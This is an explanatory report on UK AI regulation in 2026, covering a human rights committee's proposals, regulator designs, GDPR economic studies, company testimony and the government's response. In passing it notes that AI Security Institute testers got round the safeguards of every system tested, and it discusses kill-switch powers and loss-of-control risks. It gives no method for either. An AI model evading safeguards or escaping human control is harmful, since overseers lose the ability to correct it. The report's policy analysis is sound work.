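Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, opposed a single regulator in the House of Lords on 4 June 2026. He wanted existing regulators to apply a set of principles, balanced against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Another speaker in the debate agreed that principles were the right basis but wanted to put them into law (Parallel Parliament (2026)). That would address one weakness of Harper's approach, that regulators can ignore principles they have no legal duty to apply.

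#### A co-ordinating body

A co-ordinator would leave sector regulators in charge but decide which of them deals with what. Breeze gave the example of chatbots that could be either companions or therapists. Suppose a company sells a chatbot to lonely people, and some users start asking it for help with depression. The medicines regulator might be responsible if the company presents the chatbot as a treatment, Ofcom might be responsible if it counts as a regulated online service, and the ICO would have an interest in the health data. A co-ordinator could pick one of them to lead before the others spent months investigating.

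In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethics, decided that the UK did not need a new AI regulator. But it doubted that existing regulators could cope without guidance from a central body, and supported giving that role to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation by law (Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”*). The government never passed such a law, and without one ministers could easily close the centre. In 2024 the government renamed it as a unit within the science department.

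Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has proposed a stronger version. His private member's bill would create an AI Authority to make regulators' approaches consistent, look for gaps in their responsibilities and check whether the whole system works.

Computer Weekly reported that the regulators at the February hearing favoured a co-ordinating body over a single "super-regulator", but the transcript is less definite. Breeze said Ofcom would want any co-ordinating body to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. Stephenson wanted better funding first, then action on any remaining gaps. Malcolm did not choose between the designs. All three had an interest in keeping their existing responsibilities, so their views are better evidence about the practical difficulties than about which design is best.

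A body that only co-ordinates regulators cannot supply powers that none of them has. It could tell the ICO to look at a dangerous foundation model, but the ICO could not act if the danger did not involve personal data.

#### Better-funded existing regulators

More money for the EHRC would probably help the rejected applicant soonest. Stephenson said the EHRC already has strong powers to gather evidence and can examine the data behind a system if it finds signs of discrimination. With more staff, it could ask large employers for their pass rates without waiting for a complaint. She also wanted to do more on social security and criminal justice, where she thought regulation was weaker.

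Restoring the EHRC's spending power would take an extra £9 million a year. That is less than 2% of the £500 million the Prime Minister's Office says the Budget added for AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services. The £500 million may be spread over several years, but the difference is still large. Ministers could pay the £9 million without a new Act, and doing so would fit their preference for existing regulators. In Narayan (2026), a letter to the business committee's chair, the minister said ministers were examining how those regulators needed to respond, while keeping other interventions under consideration.

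But money would not give anyone the power to stop a dangerous model from being released. Recruitment would still have no regulator of its own, and the EHRC would still mostly investigate tools after employers had started using them.

#### Combining them

The government could combine these options by increasing the EHRC's budget now and asking Parliament for a smaller AI regulator than the committee's description suggests. This body would oversee foundation model developers, approve high-risk systems in areas without a suitable regulator, and pass other complaints to the regulators that already cover them. The medicines regulator would keep medical AI, and Ofcom would keep online safety.

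Such a regulator would still have to settle disputes about where its responsibilities ended. The AI Bill could help by setting it a deadline for deciding who leads on each complaint, and by requiring it to take the case itself if no other regulator had the power to act. The applicant would then have to contact only one body, and a regulator would be obliged to respond.

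## Would such a law hold back growth and innovation?

Approvals, tests and records cost money, and the companies that build and use AI would pay for most of them. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights says none of its proposals need compromise the use of AI for economic growth "where it can be done safely".

This is probably too optimistic. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, seems to have reduced investment and helped large firms at the expense of small ones, at least for a while. But the GDPR covers nearly every digital business, while the committee wants heavy duties only for high-risk AI. The cost to Britain would depend mostly on how many products count as high-risk and how clear the duties are.

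### Why does the committee expect so little harm?

The words "where it can be done safely" make the claim easier to defend. If a retailer had to stop using a biased screening tool that saved it £50,000 a year, the committee would not count the lost saving as growth worth keeping. Its summary ends by quoting a witness who said, "The only growth worth having is one that protects human rights." That is a reasonable moral view, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how much growth Britain would lose.

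Some supporters of regulation want a slowdown. The consultant Kay Firth-Butterfield told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the safeguards she helps companies adopt shape innovation without hindering it. But at the same hearing she suggested compulsory insurance for AI as "maybe the fastest way of slowing down" while people considered human rights.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' main economic argument is that its rules would be proportionate, with few requirements for low-risk systems and no "unjustified burdens on businesses". If the AI Bill made today's patchy law clearer, it could also save companies some legal fees.

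Witnesses and politicians added that people will use AI more if they trust it. Handley Gill pointed out that the government itself had said the right rules would "drive AI trust and adoption across the economy". In a Lords debate in June 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Lord Holmes argued that innovators and investors needed an AI law as much as citizens did. Clement-Jones (2025), in *AI regulation does not stifle innovation*, made a similar argument and was optimistic about AI's role in finding treatments for Parkinson's disease.

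The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 how a lack of trust can shrink a market. Suppose retailers would pay £50,000 for a fair recruitment tool but only £10,000 for a biased one, because it might lead to legal claims. If half the tools are biased and retailers can't tell which, they will pay about £30,000 at most. A careful vendor with costs of £35,000 per sale then cannot sell its tool without losing money. If retailers trusted an official check, the vendor could charge up to £50,000, so it would benefit as long as the check added less than £15,000 to the cost of each sale.

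### The case against a new law

Much of the cost of compliance is the same for small and large firms. Spending £300,000 a year on it would take up 15% of sales for a recruitment software vendor with sales of £2 million, but 0.15% for one with sales of £200 million. The small vendor might give up or sell itself to the large one. In an earlier Lords debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, a speaker warned that extensive rules could strengthen the companies that already dominate the market and "throttle domestic industry".

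Foreign developers could also launch products elsewhere first, leaving British companies without tools their competitors already had. Investors might prefer start-ups in countries with fewer rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause its AI Act for two years because they thought unclear and overlapping rules were making Europe less competitive.

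In early 2024, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee argued that Britain could fall behind because the government was focusing too narrowly on AI safety, according to Tech Monitor. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, still wanted the government to address the risks, but in a "proportionate and practical" way. The Lords committee and the human rights committee therefore disagree partly about how much regulation is proportionate.

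The human rights committee does not mention a firm's size as a reason for lighter duties. A good reason not to exempt small firms is that a company with five employees can sell a tool that screens a million applicants. Instead of exempting small firms, the government could give them free advice, standard forms and lower approval fees.

### What did the companies tell the committee?

None of the four AI companies threatened to leave Britain if it regulated AI. The three large ones mostly praised the British approach, but Britain had no AI law at the time.

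Alexandria Walden of Google told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that regulating AI was necessary, but that lawmakers should first check that existing law had real gaps. She opposed duplicate laws and preferred to leave each industry to its own regulator. If an accountant relied on AI and got someone's tax bill wrong, for example, she thought the bodies that oversee tax advisers should set the rules. Google has an interest in this arrangement, which puts most of the responsibility on the accountant. Baroness Kennedy asked why the companies that make the profits should not be responsible. Walden replied that responsibility depended on the harm and each company's part in it.

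Rob Sherman of Meta also wanted existing regulators to take the lead, and called the British approach "in some ways a global model". If ministers agreed, Meta would avoid a new regulator with power over its models. But he also wanted governments to invest more in testing AI together, and praised the AI Security Institute.

Microsoft's evidence also supported the Joint Committee on Human Rights. "People will not embrace and use a technology that they do not trust," Ginny Badanes told the committee, adding that strong regulation would increase trust. She mainly recommended "interoperable risk-based obligations" on high-impact and highly capable systems, which is fairly close to the committee's risk tiers. Microsoft sells AI to businesses and governments, so it would benefit if regulation made them more confident about buying it.

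#### Common international standards

Sherman said Meta, like Microsoft, would welcome more consistent rules across countries because Meta does not build separate models for Britain, France and the United States. It can more easily adapt a service like Instagram to local law, he said. When asked about universal rules, Walden pointed to work by the UN, the OECD and technical standards bodies.

Common standards would save these companies money, and Badanes also argued that inconsistent rules could fail to deal with the real risks. But countries can take years to agree on standards, and companies can cite the prospect of agreement to argue for delaying national laws. Badanes acknowledged that her industry could cope with inconsistency: "we are big companies; we will figure it out." A small British vendor selling in London and Paris would find it much harder, so it may have more to gain from common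 standards than Microsoft does.

#### Locai Labs

Locai Labs, a start-up that had raised just £1 million, was the strongest supporter of regulation. Its chief executive, James Drayson, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that regulation was "not an obstacle to innovation" but "an enabler of trust". He called the current framework inadequate and wanted an independent body with access to all the data developers use to train foundation models. He also said clear rules would stop large technology companies from finding loopholes.

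This is some evidence that not all small firms fear regulation, but Locai is not a typical small firm. It advertises its chatbot as a responsible British alternative to ChatGPT and says it never trains models on users' data. Strict rules on training data would therefore fit its marketing and cause more trouble for its larger rivals than for Locai. The committee questioned no other British start-up that builds foundation models.

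### What happened after the GDPR?

The GDPR took effect in May 2018, when Britain was still in the EU. It applied to many companies on the same day, so economists have been able to study its effects in some detail.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman (2018) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Assuming investment would otherwise have followed the same trend in both places, they estimated that the law reduced the number of weekly deals in the EU by 17.6% and the average deal size by 39.6%, relative to the United States. But their data ended in September 2018, so some investors may just have been waiting to see how regulators would apply the law.

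Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the GDPR led about a third of apps to leave, and that the number of new apps then fell by half. These effects are large, but it is harder to be sure of the cause because developers worldwide had to comply if they wanted European users, which left no comparable group of apps outside the law.

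Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that the GDPR also helped the largest companies. They tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside firms that supplied tools such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, although the effect lasted in advertising.

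This last result probably applies to the committee's proposals. A retailer afraid of breaking a new law may choose a recruitment tool from a well-known company, even if a smaller vendor's tool is fairer. The fall in the number of apps is a poor guide to the proposals' effects, because most apps handle personal data but few would count as high-risk AI. The investment study is partly relevant. It suggests investors may hold back when they do not know what a law requires, which is a good reason for the government to publish the codes of practice before companies have to follow them.

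These studies do not cover prior approval. The approval of medical devices in the US is a closer comparison. Ariel Dora Stern (2017) found that regulators took about seven months longer to approve the first device of a new kind than the next one.

#### Can regulators attract investment?

In 2016 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first regulatory sandbox, where companies test new products on real customers under supervision. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues (2020) at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms that joined the sandbox raised 15% more capital afterwards than firms that did not. The regulator chose who could join, so some of these firms might have attracted investors anyway, though the researchers tried to account for this.

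William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that his office had run sandboxes for five years, and that growth and protection "do not need to be in tension". The government plans more sandboxes under its Regulating for Growth Bill, according to Parallel Parliament. The committee's summary does not mention sandboxes, but they would fit its proposals well, because a small vendor could use one to collect the evidence it needed for approval.

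### How much would compliance cost?

The best-known cost estimates come from a 2021 study for the European Commission, done before lawmakers settled the final text of the AI Act. For a high-risk system costing €170,000 to develop, the Commission expected the requirements to add about €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that the system met them. Together, these add 5% to 9% to the development cost.

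A company without a quality management system (internal procedures for controlling how it develops its products) would pay much more. The study estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it would cost €71,400 a year. Many medical device makers already have one, but a new recruitment software firm probably does not.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used the study to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. Several of the study's researchers objected that their highest estimate, an extra 17%, applied only to high-risk systems and to companies that had none of the necessary procedures in place. If a tenth of spending on AI went on high-risk systems, an extra 17% on that tenth would add only 1.7% to the total.

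The committee's scheme could cost more than the EU's for each high-risk product because it includes prior approval and gives more duties to deployers. But British companies that sell high-risk systems in the EU will have to meet the EU's rules anyway. If the AI Bill accepted the same tests and documents, these companies would pay mainly for the additional British requirements, while companies that sell only in Britain would pay the full cost of complying.

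### Would companies withhold products or invest elsewhere?

Several AI products reached the EU months after they appeared in other countries.

| Product | United States | UK | EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | October 2024 | March 2025 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Late 2024 | March 2025 | Competition rules for large platforms |
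| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | February 2025 | OpenAI named no particular law |

Products usually launched later in the EU than in Britain, but the AI Act did not cause most of these delays, because its rules for models began only in August 2025. Sora was also late in Britain, which had no AI law. These cases show that companies will postpone a launch over legal problems, but not how they would respond to the AI Bill.

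Britain has less bargaining power than the EU. A company that avoids the EU gives up a market of about 450 million people, compared with 69 million in Britain. Britain should therefore be wary of adding its own requirements where the EU's are good enough.

The evidence from investment is weaker. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in AI in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States, $4.5 billion in Britain and $4.3 billion in Sweden. Having no AI law did not bring Britain close to the American total, and Sweden, an EU member, almost matched Britain with less than a sixth of its population. But a few large deals can change a small country's total, and the EU's rules for high-risk AI had not yet taken effect.

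### Would regulation make people trust AI?

Most people in the UK support regulating AI. In late 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in the UK, and 72% said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in a similar survey about two years earlier. In the 2024 survey, 88% also thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG found that only 42% of people in the UK were willing to trust AI and that 80% thought it needed regulation.

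These results support the committee's claim that people want more protection, but not necessarily its claim about growth. Someone can distrust a chatbot and still use it every day. A job applicant usually has no say in whether software screens her CV, so her distrust will not stop an employer from buying the software.

In a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics, 39% of firms said that difficulty finding a use for AI was a barrier to using it, 21% mentioned cost and 16% a lack of expertise. An AI law would do little to help firms find uses for AI and could raise their costs. It might help firms without experts if they could rely on a regulator's checks.

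The pollsters also did not ask people what they would give up for more regulation. It would be useful to know how many would still want independent checks if the checks delayed a new AI assistant by five months or added £2 a month to its price.

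## How has the government responded?

The government was due to reply on 14 November 2026 but does not seem to have done so by early December. Ministers have made it fairly clear in other ways that they want existing regulators to deal with most AI at the point where people use it, and new laws only for particular dangers.

The government's position is a retreat from what Labour promised in 2024. Since the committee reported, ministers have moved quickly against AI-assisted hacking and systems that escape human control, but have done much less about discrimination, privacy and redress.

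### The promised law

The current approach began in March 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper (a policy statement that often comes before a bill) with five principles for AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and get redress. Existing regulators would apply the principles in their own industries. They had no legal duty to do so, although the government expected to create one later.

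The last principle is close to the right to an effective remedy, so the committee's disagreement with this approach is probably less about its aims than about whether the law should enforce them.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government Response* (2024) to a Lords report on large language models predicted that these models would change society as much as the internet had. It gave their possible benefits as the reason for a "pro-innovation" approach.

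Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July repeated the idea more cautiously and did not list an AI bill. In January 2025 the government agreed with a Commons committee that Britain needed AI-specific legislation, and said it would soon publish a consultation, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

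By October 2025 the government had still not published the consultation. A witness told the human rights inquiry of rumours that it had been delayed until the new year, according to the transcript published by UK Parliament. The witness expected a very narrow bill, because the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". Even if Labour had kept its promise, the law might not have helped someone rejected by an ordinary recruitment tool.

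The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI regulation bill, although Labour had promised new rules for AI companies less than two years earlier. Peers complained about the omission in a debate on 4 June (Hansard, 2026). The speech did announce the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let companies test new products, including AI, under relaxed rules. Lord Clement-Jones warned that, according to the government's briefing notes, ministers could permanently disapply a law after a successful trial.

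### The minister's case for existing law

Kanishka Narayan gave the fullest defence of this approach at the committee's last hearing, on 25 February 2026. He started from the view that existing laws apply to AI as they do to any other tool. The strongest argument for this view is that laws like the Equality Act do not need to define AI and do not go out of date when the technology changes.

He also thought ministers could act faster by dealing with one harm at a time. After meeting bereaved families, he and the Secretary of State made content that encourages suicide or self-harm a priority under the Online Safety Act, so platforms have to look for it and not just respond to complaints. When they found that the Act might not cover some chatbots, they asked for powers in a bill already before Parliament. A general law could take much longer. The Online Safety Act became law four and a half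 years after the white paper that proposed it.

Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that "static forms of regulation" might not suit a technology that changes so quickly. The government was designing an AI Growth Lab, where companies could test AI with some rules relaxed. It had asked the public which rules should stay in force, and Narayan said his own priorities were those protecting human rights, workers' rights and intellectual property.

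This is a serious argument. It is strongest where a harm is easy to recognise and an existing regulator has the power to stop it, but it depends on someone looking for gaps in existing regulation.

#### Who is looking for the gaps?

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, attended the hearing as a guest. She reminded Narayan that her committee's predecessor had asked in 2023 for an analysis of where the law on AI fell short. He replied that he had "not seen a single look" at this across government. The only clear example he gave of a gap that ministers had found and acted on was online safety. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had reviewed their own gaps, but offered to ask them.

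An approach that relies on fixing gaps as they appear has a big weakness in areas such as recruitment, which has no regulator of its own. Nobody in particular would be responsible for noticing that job applicants lacked protection.

Narayan said that ministers learned where to act from regular reviews of each set of rules and from public feedback. Lord Murray, a Conservative member, gave a counterexample. In 2024 an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions used to look for benefit fraud turned out to produce discriminatory results, and Murray said the government noticed only because campaigners had challenged it. Narayan could not remember whether the system was AI or a simpler statistical model, though by his own argument the distinction should not have mattered.

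Murray also asked whether people could get adequate redress for harm caused by AI. Narayan listed the courts, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Online Safety Act's complaints system, but he worried that people who cause harm would automate faster than the regulators trying to stop them. When Murray suggested that the warning light on the minister's dashboard was "blinking yellow rather than green", Narayan did not claim it was green and said the government needed to monitor the question closely.

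The minister answered several other questions by promising to write to the committee, including one about how anyone checks that organisations provide the four safeguards on automated decisions. Some of these questions were outside his job, since another minister was responsible for AI in public services. But the committee could reasonably take that as support for its complaint that responsibility for AI is too scattered.

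#### The AI Security Institute and the Framework Convention

Onwurah pointed out that testers had got round the safeguards of every system covered in a December 2025 report by AISI. She asked whether the government planned to give the institute a basis in law. Narayan said he had seen no reason to change AISI's design, because no other country's institute had such good access to models before release.

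In February, Narayan argued that AISI's access was good enough without a law. Seven months later, AISI lost that access for 17 days because of the White House's request to developers. In October, Narayan told MPs that ministers had spent weeks working with AI companies and the US government to "retain access". They succeeded, so the voluntary system survived, but whether access is good enough without a law now depends partly on the US government's goodwill.

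Narayan told Sir Desmond Swayne that he saw "no significant obstacles" to putting the Council of Europe's Framework Convention into effect. Nearly 18 months after Britain had signed it, he attributed the delay to the amount of work involved. It was "still an open question" whether the government would apply the convention's obligations to all private companies. The committee is therefore partly asking ministers to settle that question when it calls for the convention to be given full effect.

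### The Lords debate of June 2026

Most of the 17 peers who spoke before the minister in the June debate wanted some form of AI legislation, though peers who want a bill are more likely to turn up to discuss one. Lord Holmes wanted a law covering every sector, and Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, preferred a single regulator. Lord Tarassenko wanted to make AISI an independent statutory body so that a future government could not quietly close it. Baroness Harding asked for a commission like Mary Warnock's inquiry into embryo research before anyone drafted a bill.

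Lord Young of Acton was the clearest opponent. He worried about the burden on small companies and argued that Anthropic's decision to let AISI test its Mythos model showed that companies already had a commercial reason to take safety seriously. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same model. He said Anthropic had chosen not to release it to the public because of what it could do, and that a company that cared more about profit might have released it. Watson's argument seems stronger, because one developer's good behaviour is weak evidence about the others.

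Baroness Lloyd, the technology minister who replied, defended regulation at the point of use. She said regulators understand the risks and the companies in their own sectors, and that the government had written to 19 regulators in January to ask how they would support safe innovation with AI. She also said AISI had tested more than 30 models and that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards as a result.

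Lord Harper, who opposes a single regulator, asked Lloyd why the government had dropped its 2024 promise of a law. She answered that AI is a general-purpose technology with many applications. That was already true in 2024, so it does not explain the change. It also does not address the original argument for the law, that some risks begin with the few companies that build the most powerful models, before anyone uses those models.

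Holmes then asked what happens in an area with no competent regulator. Lloyd talked about balancing consistency with rules that suit each sector but did not say who would act. Baroness Alexander, another Labour peer, had asked when the consultation would start, but the minister gave no date.

### What changed under Andy Burnham?

Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and quickly broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that an urgent question put the new administration under pressure to clarify its funding and strategy for AI and science. The Joint Committee on Human Rights noted that Narayan's new job, which lets him attend Cabinet, is split between the Cabinet Office and the enlarged business department. Because the Cabinet Office co-ordinates the rest of government, he should be better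 placed than he was in February to press other departments about how they use AI.

On 28 September, two weeks after the committee reported, Lord Wood of Anfield answered a written question on behalf of the Foreign Office. He said that Britain remained committed to having existing regulators oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". Lloyd had described the same policy under the previous Prime Minister. Lord Wood's answer was about international co-operation and did not mention the committee's report.

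Ministers were more flexible about national security. They rejected Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence but were exploring narrower measures. In a September letter to the business committee, Narayan said other interventions were still under consideration. He did not rule out an AI Bill but made no commitments.

#### A power to shut down dangerous models

Shortly before the committee published its report, peers and MPs proposed a legal power to switch off an AI model in an emergency. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported the peers' call and the view that British companies would also have to rely less on foreign technology.

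The Cabinet Office rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI. A spokesperson told the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model there would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is very worried about superintelligence, agreed that a switch would do little to protect Britain from systems built in the United States.

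The government is right that a shutdown power would be limited against an attack from abroad, but it could still help with smaller emergencies inside the country. Suppose hospitals across England used the same model to sort urgent referrals, and an update made it miss signs of sepsis. Shutting the model down there could protect patients even if it were still available in California.

A sudden shutdown would also cause harm if hospitals had no other way to sort their patients. Swayne had raised this in February, when he asked how a public service would continue if its AI broke the law. Narayan agreed that services needed back-up systems. A shutdown power would have to come with a duty to maintain those systems.

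The committee's proposed regulator would be able to remove systems from the market, which is a similar power. The government has not said whether it objects to this for the same reason.

#### The October measures

On 12 October Narayan announced measures against the risks of advanced AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement to MPs, he explained that he was extending pilot projects which had already used AI to find and fix 1,352 security weaknesses in the software of 18 government departments. Officials would plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. A taskforce under Lord Vallance, reporting to the Prime Minister, would lead the wider work.

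Narayan also said that government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their technology. In February he had told the committee not to think of AI as "some radically new magical thing" and welcomed a shift in international talks from long-term dangers to people's everyday experience. In October he said that AI could matter more than the steam engine. The statement opens with deepfake fraud and apps that create fake nudes, but most of its measures address cyberattacks and loss of control.

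The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes Narayan as promising to "legislate wherever necessary". He also appealed to companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but he did not announce a power to stop them. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, asked whether the pledges went far enough, which is a fair question because several were promises to explore, consider or plan.

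The government acted on one pledge within a week by tabling an amendment on 19 October to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services and their suppliers. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim is to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. The details would come later, in regulations and a consultation with industry.

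Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for UnHerd, argues that under the new clause an AI developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company used its model, wherever the developer was based. The government could then inspect the developer, make it test its models and penalise it for refusing. If Smith is right, this is the closest ministers have come to the committee's view that responsibility should start with the companies that build AI. But the clause is about the security of essential services, so it would have little effect on the vendor of a biased recruitment tool.

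Smith opposes the clause, partly because Parliament had so little time to examine it. That is a reasonable complaint about a power this broad, and it shows a problem with adding AI rules to other bills late. She also warns that regulation delays access to new models. She cites research that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, relative to the United States. Britain had no AI law at the time, so something else must explain at least some of the British delays.

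On 16 November the House of Lords National Resilience Committee said that the bill lacked the security standards the country needed, and urged ministers to widen its scope and fund regulators properly (Martin, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, 2026). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026).

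#### Proposal by proposal

Without a formal reply, the best guide to the government's view of each proposal is what ministers have said and done elsewhere.

| Committee's proposal | Government's position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A dedicated AI Bill | No bill announced; ministers prefer to legislate on particular harms |
| A single AI regulator | Existing regulators stay in charge |
| Prior approval of high-risk systems | AISI tests advanced models by agreement, but developers do not need its approval |
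| Due diligence by developers | New powers over some developers, aimed at cyber security |
| Bans on some uses | A planned law would regulate facial recognition, not ban it |
| Stronger safeguards on automated decisions | Narayan defended the safeguards in the 2025 Act |
| Full effect for the Framework Convention | Signed but not ratified |
| A ban on building superintelligence | No British ban; Burnham wants international agreement on human control |

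### The missed deadline

On 17 November, three days after the deadline, ten campaigners and researchers wrote to Burnham to complain that the government had not replied. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) gives the text. The signatories asked for an AI Bill that would, at a minimum:

1. put compulsory duties on organisations throughout the AI lifecycle;
2. prohibit AI that is fundamentally incompatible with human rights;
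3. guarantee an independent oversight body with enough power and money to hold organisations to account;
4. ratify the Framework Convention;
5. contain no exceptions or exemptions that would weaken the protection of rights.

The first four demands closely follow the committee's report. The fifth may go further, depending on which exceptions the signatories had in mind. It is also in some tension with the fourth, because the convention lets states exempt activities that protect national security. Ratification should be the easiest demand to meet, because ministers can normally ratify a treaty once they have laid it before Parliament for 21 sitting days without either House objecting. They do not need to wait for an AI Bill.

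Four of the organisations behind the letter (Glitch, Big Brother Watch, Privacy International and JUSTICE) had given evidence in person to the inquiry, so their support for its conclusions is not very surprising. They said the silence might reflect a wider habit of overlooking human rights in AI policy. The October measures fit that explanation, but a slow reply could also have a more ordinary cause, such as several departments having to agree on the text. Open Rights Group published the letter on its website on 1 December alongside a petition, so it probably had not seen a reply by then.

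#### What can the committee do now?

The two-month deadline is a convention, and ministers face no penalty for missing it. The committee can write to Narayan, call him back to explain the delay, or report to both Houses that it has had no answer. It can also ask for a debate, which would make a minister defend the government's position in public but would not oblige the government to change it.

If ministers reject the report, the committee can publish their reasons and respond to them. Its members would probably achieve more by tabling amendments to other bills. They could propose, for example, that the Regulating for Growth Bill require companies to test for discrimination before joining a sandbox, and that the Police Reform Bill limit facial recognition. No party has a majority in the Lords, so the government can lose votes there, although the Commons can reverse those defeats.

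#### How often do committees get their way?

The best-known figures come from Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London, who studied seven Commons committees between 1997 and 2010. In *Selective Influence* (2011), they estimated that governments accepted about 40% of the committees' recommendations and carried out a similar share. About a third of the recommendations that called for significant policy changes succeeded.

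These figures are old and do not cover joint committees. They also do not show how many recommendations became law, because a government can carry out many of them by publishing information or changing its guidance. At the same rates, ministers would carry out seven or eight of the human rights committee's 20 recommendations. But that average is a poor guide here, because most of the main proposals depend on a single AI Bill and will fail together if ministers refuse to introduce one.

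Ministers have changed their minds about AI before. In May 2026 they confirmed to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that they no longer favoured a broad copyright exception for training AI (*Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*, 2026). They had already announced this in March, and the committee was only one of many critics, so it is hard to know how much difference its report made.

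Even a positive reply from the government might not lead to a law. In January 2025 it told the Commons science committee that Britain needed AI-specific legislation, which is the main thing the human rights committee was still calling for in 2026.
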